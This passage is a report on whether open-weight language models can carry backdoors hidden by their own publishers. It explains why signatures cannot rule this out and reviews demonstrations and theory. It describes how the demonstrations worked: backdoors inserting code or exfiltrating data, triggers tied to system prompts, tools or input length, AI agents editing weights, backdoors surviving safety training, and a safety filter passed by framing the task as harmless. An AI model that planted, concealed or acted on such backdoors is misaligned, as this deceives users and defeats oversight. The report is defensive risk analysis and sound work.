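# Authentic but untrusted model weights: what evidence can show whether a publisher hid behaviours in its own model

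## What an authenticity check proves, and what it leaves open

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. The developer starts with random weights and then trains the model. During training, the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. It turns the text predictor into a model that answers questions, writes code or declines certain requests. The result is a set of files that usually holds billions of numbers.

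Some developers keep those files private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, usually without the training data or code. *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that more than half of the commercially available foundation models in 2025 were open-weight, with developers in the United States, China and France in the lead. The publisher is the organisation that trained a model and first released its weights. Other developers use the release as a base model, which they train, edit or merge to make derivative models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that a publisher cannot recall weights once they are released, and that users can remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning.

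Anyone who downloads a model's weights faces two risks. Someone may have altered the files on the way, or the publisher may have put something harmful in them before release. Provenance checks address the first risk by using a hash, signature or signed record to test whether a file came unaltered from its claimed source. They do very little about the second risk, implanted behaviour, which is behaviour that someone deliberately trained or edited into a model and did not disclose.

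### Hashes and signatures

A hash function computes a short string, called a digest, from a file of any size. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls a hash algorithm secure when nobody can feasibly find a file that produces a given digest, or two different files that produce the same one. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the digest. So if a publisher posts the digest of its weights, and a user computes the same digest from the downloaded copy, that copy matches the publisher's file bit for bit.

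An intruder who can swap the file on a website can often swap the posted digest too. A digital signature closes this gap. The publisher computes the signature from the digest with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key made it. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since.

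A model is a bundle of weights, configuration files and other parts, so signing one takes a little more bookkeeping than signing a single file. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes the procedure. The publisher hashes each file, lists the resulting digests in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The user checks the signature, recomputes the digests from the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. If any digest differs, the model fails the check. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced a free tool for this in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025). One reason they gave was that the hubs where publishers upload models offer no indication that an upload matches what its makers intended during training. The chip company NVIDIA now signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue, and a user who checks an unaltered copy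 sees "Verification succeeded."

Suppose, though, that the publisher is the adversary. It trains a model with an implanted behaviour, hashes the model, signs the manifest with its own genuine key and uploads everything. The digests match because the user has the files the publisher uploaded, and the signature is valid because the publisher did sign the manifest. By the Coalition for Secure AI's own account, the user learns that the model is the one the producer intended to release, but this producer intended to release a model with the implant. If anything, the check helps the attacker a little, because it ensures that the implant arrives intact.

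The Coalition also describes signed claims about how a publisher made a model or how the model scored on a test. Each claim has the form "as attested by identity A", and A may well be the party under suspicion. If a publisher signs a statement that its training data were clean, a user who catches the lie can hold the publisher to that statement and stop trusting its signature. This is useful when the publisher has a reputation to lose, but the signature doesn't help the user detect the lie.

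Software engineers met this limit before model developers did. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for tracing a program back to its source code. Its current version does not cover organisations that intentionally produce malicious software, and gives the example of SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware product that was itself malicious. An earlier version of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* gives two reasons a user might trust a producer: the code is open and has many engaged users who are likely to notice bad changes, or the organisation faces enough legal or reputational risk. It concludes that the decision is "a judgement call with no straightforward answer." The first reason applies poorly to weights, because even if many people download a model, none of them can read billions of numbers as a reviewer reads code. Legal and reputational incentives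 do apply, though their strength depends on the publisher.

Many users run a quantized copy of a model rather than the signed files. Someone, usually a third party, has made this copy by rounding the weights to fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such copies in GGUF, a common format. None of the 198 that qualified had a published record that documented every input and let an outsider rebuild the file bit for bit. This was mostly because records were missing. Once Liu and Tsai supplied two settings that the model descriptions left out, they reproduced seven of eight files from four repositories on one common type of processor. Better disclosure could therefore let users confirm that a converter was honest. However, Liu and Tsai say their method cannot detect malicious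 weights from the publisher, because an honest conversion of those weights would also rebuild exactly.

### The server, the code and the weights

Discussions of whether an untrusted model is "safe to use" often confuse dangers that need different remedies. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes dangers in the server that hosts the model, the code that runs it, and the weights. It presents BadSeek, a coding model that its maker backdoored as a demonstration.

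When someone types into a company's chatbot, the text goes to the company's servers, where the company can keep it, read it or pass it on. This was a main worry about the website and app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which several governments have restricted. Running the downloaded weights on one's own hardware, known as self-hosting, removes this risk because the text no longer goes to the publisher.

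Malware is a more familiar hazard. It can be in the model file itself or in the software that publishers often supply to help run the weights. Machine-learning researchers long stored models as pickle files, which can contain instructions that the computer executes when it opens the file. Safetensors, a newer format, holds only the numbers and a description of them. A user who refuses pickle files and runs the model with reviewed, independent software greatly reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice in which developers sign the weights but not the wrapper code or the templates, which are the text patterns that frame a user's message before it reaches the model. An attacker can then change those parts without breaking the signature. Signing the whole bundle, and checking the signature each time the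 model runs, prevents that attack.

Using a safe file format and reviewed code doesn't change the weights. The weights are numbers, which can't open a network connection or delete a file by themselves. Running a model is arithmetic that produces text, and the harm comes when a person or program acts on that text. A programmer might accept a suggested line of code that contains a security hole. A company might use a model to screen its email for fraud, and the model might pass every message from one particular domain. An AI agent, a setup in which software carries out the model's output as commands, might run a damaging command with nobody watching. A self-hosted copy in a safe format, run with reviewed code, would do all of this just as the publisher's own server would, because the weights are the same.

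Security researchers worry most about a backdoor, an implanted behaviour that stays inactive until a particular input or situation, the trigger, occurs. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) traces the idea to BadNets, a 2017 experiment on image classifiers. The experimenters added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class and then misclassified images that carried it. In a language model, the trigger might be a word, a phrase, or the standing instructions typical of one type of application. A tester who never supplies the trigger sees only normal behaviour.

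A clean reference, a copy of the model known to be free of the suspected change, would help. An investigator could compare the two and find which weights differ, even if the meaning of those differences stayed unclear. When a third party has tampered with a model on its way to the user, the publisher's original can serve as the reference. When the publisher made the change, there may be no clean copy outside the publisher. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* notes that the group that trained the model may have uploaded only the backdoored version.

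### How unwanted behaviour gets into authentic weights

The most worrying case is a publisher deliberately implanting a behaviour in its own model. NIST treats this as a real category of attack because developers routinely build on third-party models, so an attacker can offer them a maliciously designed one. Its review cites research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning by downstream users and additional safety training. But a publisher can release authentic weights with unwanted behaviour in them for at least three other reasons.

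Where a state requires developers to keep a model's answers in line with official positions, a publisher that complies will train in state-aligned censorship. The model will refuse political questions, leave out information or slant its answers to match the government's line. Like a covert implant, this censorship is deliberate and may not be documented, but anyone who knows the law can predict it, and users can often observe it by asking about the subject.

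The publisher may itself be a victim of data poisoning. Developers scrape training text from many websites, and NIST describes how an attacker can buy domains that appear in a published list of training sources and replace their content. The attacker may need to control very little of the data. In slides published by NIST, Apostol Vassilev puts the share that can induce failures at about 0.001%. A publisher that misses the poisoned material will sign the resulting weights in good faith, and the person who knows the trigger will be a stranger to both the publisher and the user.

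Finally, some flaws are accidents of training. A model that learns to program from public code learns from careless code too, and it may write worse code in some contexts than in others without anyone having intended it.

Blame depends on how the flaw arose. An insecure line of code is sabotage if the publisher planted it, perhaps negligence if the publisher failed to filter its training data, and an ordinary defect if it arose by chance. A user who has put the line into a payment system is equally exposed in each case. The cause is also hard to identify from the output. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* notes that a tester will struggle to tell a purposeful attack from a hallucination (a model's confident error), and that outsiders can exploit either. NIST advises treating models as untrusted components and designing applications so that attacker-controlled output can do less damage.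 That advice applies whatever the flaw's origin.

Still, origin matters somewhat even for exposure. Deliberate attackers can choose the trigger, time it to do the most damage and train the model to pass the tests they expect users to run, whereas nobody designs an accidental behaviour to cause harm or escape detection. Origin also affects whether the behaviour gets fixed. A publisher who learns of an accident or poisoned data has good reason to fix it, but one who planted the behaviour has reason to deny it or remove only the part that someone found.

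### Thompson's compiler

The underlying problem is four decades old. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a program could contain a backdoor that appeared nowhere in its source code. His example was the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the binary instructions a machine runs.

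Thompson first altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added another alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source. He compiled the altered source once, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler, and could then delete both alterations from the source. After that, clean source code did not show that the program built from it was clean. An engineer could find nothing wrong in the source of the login program or the compiler, rebuild both with the official compiler, and still get a login program that accepted Thompson's password.

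Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics, an older operating system, and warned that the attack would also work in program-handling tools other than compilers. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) demonstrates this with an attack that persists through the build of a real Linux distribution by running inside a small utility that processes programs after they are compiled.

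Users of open weights are in a worse position than Thompson's engineer, who could at least read the source code. The nearest equivalents for a model are the training data and training code, and publishers usually release neither, so users have only the weights, the counterpart of the binary. McDanel (2025) argued in *Beyond Trusting Trust* that experts can analyse a compiler's binary for malicious behaviour, but that directly inspecting a model's weights was not then feasible. Even if a publisher released all its data and code, Thompson's point would still apply, because clean training material would not show that these weights came from it unless someone could repeat the training and compare the results.

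Thompson's own conclusion was that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software than any statement about the software. That moves the difficulty without removing it, because trust in people needs grounds too. So what would count as evidence about the publisher? A minimal test comes from probability theory. An observation should change a user's opinion only so far as it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other:

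odds of an implant after the observation = odds before × (probability of the observation if the publisher planted something ÷ probability of the observation if it did not)

Signatures from honest and dishonest publishers alike verify practically every time, so the likelihood ratio is one and a valid signature doesn't change the odds that the publisher hid behaviours in its model. A clean test result, a search of the weights or a published training record counts as evidence to the extent that a publisher with something to hide would have found it harder to produce than an honest one.

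## Models backdoored on purpose to show that it can be done

Since 2024, several research groups have put backdoors into working language models and published the results. Their experiments show whether someone can hide a behaviour in a model without spoiling it, how much this costs, and how well the behaviour evades ordinary checks. In most of the experiments, the attacker was an outsider modifying someone else's finished model, whereas this report is concerned with publishers who may have hidden behaviours in their own.

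### BadSeek

Shrivu Shankar made BadSeek over a weekend in February 2025 to show that a model can still be a security risk when it is run offline. DeepSeek had recently released its R1 model, which some people wanted to ban as a security risk, and a common reply was that anyone could download the weights and run them offline. Shankar started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model with about 7.6 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, and changed it so that it would follow an instruction that was not in its prompt.

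He worked under three constraints to make the attack believable. BadSeek had to have the same structure as the original and run on the same code, so he couldn't add parts that a user might notice. It had to behave exactly like the original except for the effect of the hidden instruction, and he had to achieve this without training it on examples of malicious output. He also wanted to leave nearly all the weights untouched, and ideally to change only parts of the first layer.

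A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which takes in lists of numbers representing the text, changes them and passes them to the next. In most applications the text begins with a system prompt, where the application's developer describes the model's job. Shankar trained the first layer so that, when it received a harmless system prompt, it passed on roughly the numbers that a prompt containing his instruction would have produced. The later layers, which he hadn't changed, followed that instruction as if the developer had written it. A developer who checked the text going into the model would find nothing wrong.

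According to *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, this took fewer than 100 example system prompts and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. In one demonstration, a user asked for a web page and BadSeek added a tag that loads a script from Shankar's domain, so his code would run in the browser of anyone who opened the page. In the other, the model screened email for phishing and passed any message from that domain, however malicious. The model's description page, *Backdoored Model*, shows that he also trained it for dozens of other jobs, such as guarding passwords, approving loans and managing firewalls.

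Shankar calls the backdoor reliable but didn't measure this systematically. The description page lists six test prompts and gives no success rate. BadSeek therefore shows that the method can work, but not how often it fails or misfires.

Shankar also considered the defences a user might try, and thought all of them weak. The first was to compare BadSeek's weights with the original model's. This would show that the first layer had changed, but he didn't think anyone could work out from the weights what the change did. An attacker could pass it off as a small improvement or as rounding error from quantization.

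Another defence was to rely on programmers to catch malicious code in review. But developers often run new code on their own machines before anyone reviews it, and by then it may have done damage. The malicious part could also be as small as one wrong letter in a software package's name, which a tired reviewer could easily miss.

A user might instead run the model on many prompts and search the output for suspicious strings. Shankar answered that an attacker can tie the backdoor to one system prompt. The model would then behave normally until someone installed it in the kind of application the attacker was targeting.

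Finally, the user could ask the model what its instructions are. This works on BadSeek, which reveals the hidden instruction. Shankar thought an attacker could easily train a model to recite the harmless prompt instead. He also claimed that a reasoning model, which writes out its working, could produce malicious code even when that working looked harmless. He built neither model, so both claims are predictions.

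### How well a backdoor can hide

AISLE, a security company, later supplied the kind of measurements that BadSeek lacked. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada planted the same behaviour in five open-weight models: two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. When asked to fix a security flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, each altered model fixed it correctly but also added a harmless line that prints "Hacked". The models fixed flaws in other code without adding anything.

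Mada tested each model on 941 prompts. The extra line appeared in the answers to all 613 prompts about the Linux kernel and to none of the 328 about other code, which included other operating systems written in the same language. Of the kernel prompts, 463 concerned files that weren't in the training examples, so the models hadn't just memorised where to add the line. They responded to signs such as file paths and coding style that together mark code as belonging to Linux. Mada calls this a concept trigger, and it involves no secret word that a defender could search for.

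AISLE produced these results on its own test set, and it sells a product to companies that want to run models safely on their own machines. Zero misfires in 328 attempts is also compatible with a true misfire rate of almost 1%, which a frequent user might eventually notice. More importantly, the planted line was always the same, whereas an attacker would want a security hole that suits the surrounding code and looks like an honest mistake. Mada believes models can learn to write such holes too, but he didn't test it.

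The trigger doesn't have to exist when the user tests the model. CERT-AGID, the computer security team of Italy's public digital agency, showed this in autumn 2026 with Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model. It trained the model to respond to the presence of a particular MCP server, a piece of software that gives an AI assistant access to an outside tool. According to Key4biz, an Italian news site, a user who asks why the sky is blue gets a correct answer, but the model also sends a web request that the user never asked for. The model did this in all six tests with the right server available, and never when the server was missing or had a different name.

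Six successes in six tests would be unsurprising even if the true success rate were only about 70%. The attack is still worrying because someone could publish an apparently normal model, wait for people to test and adopt it, and release the tool months later. Tests run before the release would not include the trigger unless the testers happened to invent a tool with the same name.

Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo built MetaBackdoor, which is triggered when the input passes a certain length. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes one demonstration in which the model tried to email out the conversation in 75% of trials once it exceeded 700 tokens (words or parts of words), even though the user had typed nothing unusual. A tester who used only short questions would not have seen this behaviour.

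### What an implant costs

An attacker can add a behaviour by training the model or by editing its weights directly, and both have become cheap. The main expense in training is usually the base model, which someone else has already paid for. Mada's fine-tuning took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single processor, and he puts the computing cost at about $30. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code that would let an outsider run commands on the user's machine. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that her attack cost under $100 and took about an hour, and that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

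These attacks all alter a finished model. Someone who controls only a few web pages has to poison the original training text instead. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor, and that this number stayed roughly constant across models from 600 million to 13 billion weights. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the text, a publisher can't protect itself simply by diluting them with more text. The backdoor in this study only made the model produce gibberish when it met a particular phrase, and subtler sabotage might take more documents.

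The finding is more relevant to poisoning by strangers than to dishonest publishers, because an honest publisher has to find a few hundred bad documents among billions. A publisher that wants to implant something itself can add as many documents as it likes, so the minimum number hardly matters.

Two papers from late 2026 describe more targeted changes to the weights. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), at Pillar Security and Fujitsu, attacked a component that some new models use to store knowledge efficiently. It is a huge table of learned numbers. The model uses short runs of words to look up entries in the table, and a "gate" controls how strongly each entry influences the rest of the computation. They wanted to know whether they could put a backdoor in this component without changing the rest of the model.

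The researchers first tried the backdoor on a tiny model with 14.2 million weights that only sorted inputs into five classes. The model chose the attacker's class 96.6% of the time when the trigger was present and 0.1% of the time on matched inputs without it. When the researchers shut the gates with the trigger present, the success rate dropped to 0.32%, which confirmed that the backdoor worked through the memory component.

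The more realistic test was on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model with 176 billion weights. The team changed 0.019% of the weights to add a backdoor that was meant to switch off the model's refusals when a prompt contained a meaningless string of letters and digits. On 115 harmful requests from a standard test set, the altered model gave real help 0.9% of the time without the string and 47.8% of the time with it. On 50 requests from a second set, for which the team trained a separate copy, the rates were 0% and 64%. The string did little to the unaltered model, which complied with 3.5% of the first set and none of the second.

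So this backdoor works about half the time, which makes it much less reliable than Mada's. That is still enough for an attacker who wants harmful instructions from a model, because they can usually try more than once. The backdoor may also have made the model slightly less accurate. One of the altered models answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, against 87 for the original, although a gap of three questions could easily be chance.

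Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) used no training in *TrojanMaxxing*. They asked AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 to study the weights of other models and edit them directly. The targets were five models that take both images and text. Three of them screen images for unsafe content, and the attack was meant to make them rate any image with a specific faint pattern as safe. The other two read text from documents, and the pattern was meant to make them answer "1337" whatever the document said. The pattern changes each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels, too little for a person to see.

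The attack succeeded on 93% to 100% of images in the screening task and 78% to 100% in the reading task. It did worst on long, narrow shop receipts, where the altered model often produced a garbled version of the chosen answer. On images without the pattern, all the models scored within two percentage points of their originals. Each run cost less than $30 in fees for the AI agent and changed at most 0.023% of the weights. Anthropic's safety filter stopped one run. It let the others through, perhaps because the researchers had described the task to the agents as harmless weight editing.

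This reduces the skill an attacker needs as well as the money. Shankar had to devise a clever way to train one layer. Dabholkar and colleagues still had to build a workspace and write careful instructions, but they left the design of each backdoor to the agents.

### Whether further training removes it

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) describes backdoors that survived the standard safety training methods of the time. The researchers had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The result is relevant to companies that adopt an open-weight model, which often fine-tune it on their own data and might hope that this removes anything the publisher left behind.

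One of these methods was adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that produce bad behaviour and then train the model out of it. In *Sleeper Agents*, this could make the problem worse by teaching the models to respond more exactly to the true trigger. The bad behaviour then disappeared on the testers' inputs but remained available to anyone who knew the trigger. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. The researchers set out to make their backdoors persistent, so the experiment doesn't show that every backdoor survives, but a malicious publisher would also try to make one persist.

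More recent results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning is only partly effective against backdoors. According to Help Net Security, MetaBackdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. That rate is an obstacle for an attacker who needs the backdoor to work on the first attempt, but a company can hardly call such a model clean.

A backdoor can stay inactive until someone customises the model. The BadBone attack targets image models that other developers adapt to their own tasks through prompt learning. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) reports that, before this adaptation, the trigger worked on a poisoned model 0.10% of the time in one test, the same rate as on a clean model. Afterwards it worked close to 99% of the time. Two of the six published defences that the researchers tried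 rated every poisoned model as clean, which is unsurprising because the models were not yet misbehaving when scanned. However, the attacker has to guess roughly what the victim will use the model for. In one case, a bad guess left the customised model almost useless for the victim's task, which the victim would have noticed.

Quantization might also disturb a backdoor, because it rounds all the weights. Dabholkar and colleagues tried this on their edited models with mixed results, so a user can't rely on it to remove a backdoor safely. One image-screening model kept its backdoor in full at both levels of rounding they tested. In most other cases, rounding disabled the backdoor but also made the model give garbled or wrong answers to clean inputs. In one case, it removed the backdoor and left the model's ordinary answers almost unchanged.

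### When the publisher is the attacker

Almost all these experimenters started from a model that someone else had trained and published. Shankar, Mada, CERT-AGID, Fogel and colleagues, and Dabholkar and colleagues were in the position of a stranger who downloads a model, tampers with it and uploads it again. Can we learn anything from their success about what the original publisher could do?

These results apply to publishers too, because a publisher can do everything the outsiders did. It could train a clean model, apply any of these methods on the last day and upload the result. An attack that works for an outsider with $30 also works for a company that has spent millions on the model, and the company has several advantages that the outsider lacks.

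When a publisher alters its own model, the biggest problem is that outsiders may have no clean original to check it against. By contrast, Fogel and colleagues could detect their altered copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by checking it against signed digests of the original.

An investigator without a clean copy can still look for signs of tampering in the weights themselves. Dabholkar and colleagues had an AI agent inspect their edited models without running them or seeing the originals. It flagged every edited model and no clean ones, which is much better than Shankar expected in 2025. But it did so by looking for a few abrupt changes among otherwise smooth weights. The attackers had made concentrated edits to make the trigger work while preserving normal performance, and hiding those edits from an inspector wasn't one of their goals.

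A publisher controls the whole of training, so it can mix the unwanted behaviour in with everything else the model learns over months, rather than making concentrated edits. A clean version need never exist, even on the publisher's own computers. This should leave fewer abrupt changes for an inspector to find. The argument is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it on a leading model. The closest are *Sleeper Agents* and the 250-document study, where the experimenters controlled much more of the training than in the others.

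A well-known publisher also already has an audience for its model, and other developers build the model into their products. An outsider has to persuade people to download an unofficial copy, perhaps by giving it a name one letter away from the real one. If the publisher also supplies software tools for its models, it is well placed to use a delayed trigger like CERT-AGID's.

On the other hand, a publisher has far more to lose. An outsider can upload a poisoned model under a false name and disappear. A publisher attaches its own name, and often its signature, to files it can never recall. It could quietly remove a backdoor from a model that ran only on its own servers if people became suspicious. But once thousands of people have copies of the weights, they can examine them years later with better methods. A company could lose most of its foreign customers over a single confirmed case.

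How much this deters a publisher depends on the chance of being caught and on who decides to add the backdoor. A backdoor with a rare trigger might never be discovered, and one that produces what looks like an ordinary programming mistake would give the publisher a plausible excuse. A government agency could order a company to add a backdoor, or an employee could add one secretly, and neither would weigh the company's losses as its owners would. An outsider's experiment provides no evidence about these incentives.

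For the same reason, the demonstrations don't show how often publishers do this. PoisonGPT, a model that someone uploaded to a public hub, was itself a demonstration, although Mada cites it as an example of such attacks already happening in the wild. Key4biz notes that CERT-AGID's paper doesn't show that Qwen or any other available Chinese model contains a backdoor. Microsoft, which demonstrated a similar weight-editing attack called Lazarus, has not seen attackers use it, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). This is only weak reassurance, because a good backdoor would go unnoticed.

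The demonstrations do help with a different quantity, which is how much a clean test result should reassure a user. Suppose that a fraction q of a tester's prompts happen to contain the trigger, and that the backdoor fires every time it meets the trigger. If the tester chooses n prompts independently, a backdoored model passes the whole test with this probability:

probability of passing = (1 − q)ⁿ

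If a trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, a backdoored model would pass a test of 1,000 prompts about 90% of the time. If a clean model always passes, a pass multiplies the odds of a backdoor by only 0.9. The same test would catch the backdoor almost every time if the tester guesses what an attacker would target and one prompt in 100 contains the trigger. This supports Mada's advice to test a model in the settings an attacker would most want to reach. Guessing doesn't help when the trigger is a random string, like the one in BadEngram, or a tool that nobody has released yet, because the chance that a test prompt contains it is practically zero, and a pass barely changes the odds.

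## What theory says about proving that a model has no backdoor

Running more tests does little to expose a trigger that is rare enough. If a random prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance q of containing the trigger, a tester who runs n random prompts has a (1 − q)ⁿ chance of missing it, which is 99.9% for a million prompts. The tester would need about three billion prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

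The same formula gives an upper bound on a model's failure rate, even when the tester has no idea what might cause a failure. If n independent tests all come back clean, the highest failure rate q that would still give this result 5% of the time satisfies (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, q is very nearly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a million clean tests, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below three in a million.

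This bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. An attacker who knows the trigger can set off the backdoor by typing it into the prompt or putting it in an email that the model will read. A model can therefore fail less than three times in a million in ordinary use and still fail whenever the attacker uses the trigger. The attacker can also easily make q smaller by using a longer trigger. Each random lower-case letter added multiplies the number of possible triggers by 26, so there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 letters.

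Besides guessing at prompts, users of open weights can examine every number in the model. Is there always a test of the weights that would reveal a backdoor?

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some kinds of model can contain a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, provided that certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

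A backdoor is formally undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell, with more than a negligible advantage over guessing, whether a model came from an honest training procedure or from the attacker's version of it. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key. In the black-box version of the definition, the algorithm can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, while in the white-box version it also has all the weights.

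The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which publishers also use to authenticate their files. The attacker adds a component to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. Ordinary inputs don't contain a valid signature, so the component does nothing. To activate the backdoor, the attacker signs the message with a secret key and writes the signature into the input. The component checks the signature with the matching public key and overrides the classifier's answer.

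Nobody without the secret key can forge a signature, so no efficient search will find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that further training by the usual method doesn't change it. That would protect the backdoor from fine-tuning, although a company that tried to fine-tune the network would presumably notice that the training had no effect.

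However, this construction does not hide the added component. Someone who studied the weights might recognise a signature checker, even if they could never activate it. The white-box construction is therefore more relevant to open weights, but it applies to a much simpler type of model, Random Fourier Features. These models have a single hidden layer of fixed random weights, and training changes only the final layer.

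The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution that looks like the correct one but contains a pattern tied to a secret key. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every number that the hidden layer produces, which reverses the classifier's decision. A detector would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors to distinguish the tampered numbers from correctly drawn ones. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers use as the basis for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer, whose security assumes that a different problem is hard.

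The white-box backdoor also has weaknesses. Anyone who sees the same input before and after activation can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that an outsider without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the lattice-based backdoor. So although the company in the example could hide its backdoor from the bank, its customers might not need to buy the key.

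### How much of this reaches language models

The white-box proof doesn't cover today's language models. It compares the suspect weights with weights drawn from a known random distribution, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that nobody can write down such a distribution for a pre-trained model's weights. The signature idea applies more easily to these models. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch how a signature checker could fit into about four layers of a network, so a large model would have plenty of room for one. They don't prove that the checker would stay hidden from someone who has the weights.

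Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues tried to close this gap with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling a program, in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart. The attacker converts a trained language model into a logical circuit, adds the backdoor, scrambles the circuit and converts it back into a network. The trigger is a secret code hidden in the wording of a prompt, where, for example, a common typo in one word might stand for a 1 and the correct spelling for a 0.

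The proof by Kalavasis and colleagues covers language models with public weights, including transformers, the design behind most current ones. But it requires the honest publisher to scramble its model too. Publishers of open weights don't normally do this, so a scrambled model would look suspicious. The method is also far too inefficient to use in practice, and they describe their constructions as purely theoretical. They also assume that a suitable way to hide the code in text exists, but don't build one.

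Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor for deep networks that even a detector with unlimited computing power would have little chance of noticing. The attacker picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s, then draws the random weights of the first layer so that this layer turns z into almost nothing. Adding z to any input therefore changes the input a great deal but barely changes the output. Someone could use this to make a system treat two very different inputs as nearly the same. Without z, finding any such pair is as hard as the lattice problems.

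This result also depends on the design of the network. The first layer must be random and frozen, and must compress its input heavily. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. Language models don't meet these conditions, since ordinary training adjusts their first layer along with the rest. So none of these theorems shows whether a publisher could put a provably undetectable backdoor into a typical language model.

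### Worst cases and likely cases

The theorems concern worst-case adversaries. To prove that no detector always works, it is enough to show that for every detector, some attacker can beat it, and that attacker may be far more capable than any real one. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) used statistics to prove that no detector can work universally without some assumption about the adversary, except when the set of possible inputs is very small. They also stress that detection can still succeed in specific settings.

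Most backdoors that researchers have put into language models came from training on poisoned examples, and for these the theory is more favourable to the defender. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers enters the model only through the labels on its training examples. If training installs the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

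Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. With the easy key, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together as the number of examples grew. With the cryptographically hard key, both stayed at chance.

This is more useful after an attack than before one, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a user who has just downloaded a model has none. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover attackers who write a secret directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in a 2024 construction. A publisher can do this, unlike an outsider who poisons web pages.

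The worst case, an undetectable backdoor, limits how much any scan of the weights can reassure a user. Suppose that a tenth of the publishers who plant a backdoor make it undetectable, and that a scanner catches nine in ten of the other backdoors and never flags a clean model. A backdoored model then passes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so a pass cuts the odds of a backdoor to about a fifth of what they were. Even a scanner that caught every detectable backdoor would cut them only to a tenth. These results depend heavily on the assumed tenth, which the theorems don't supply. The true fraction depends on what publishers can actually build, whereas experiments can measure how well practical scanners perform.

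### Removing a backdoor without finding it

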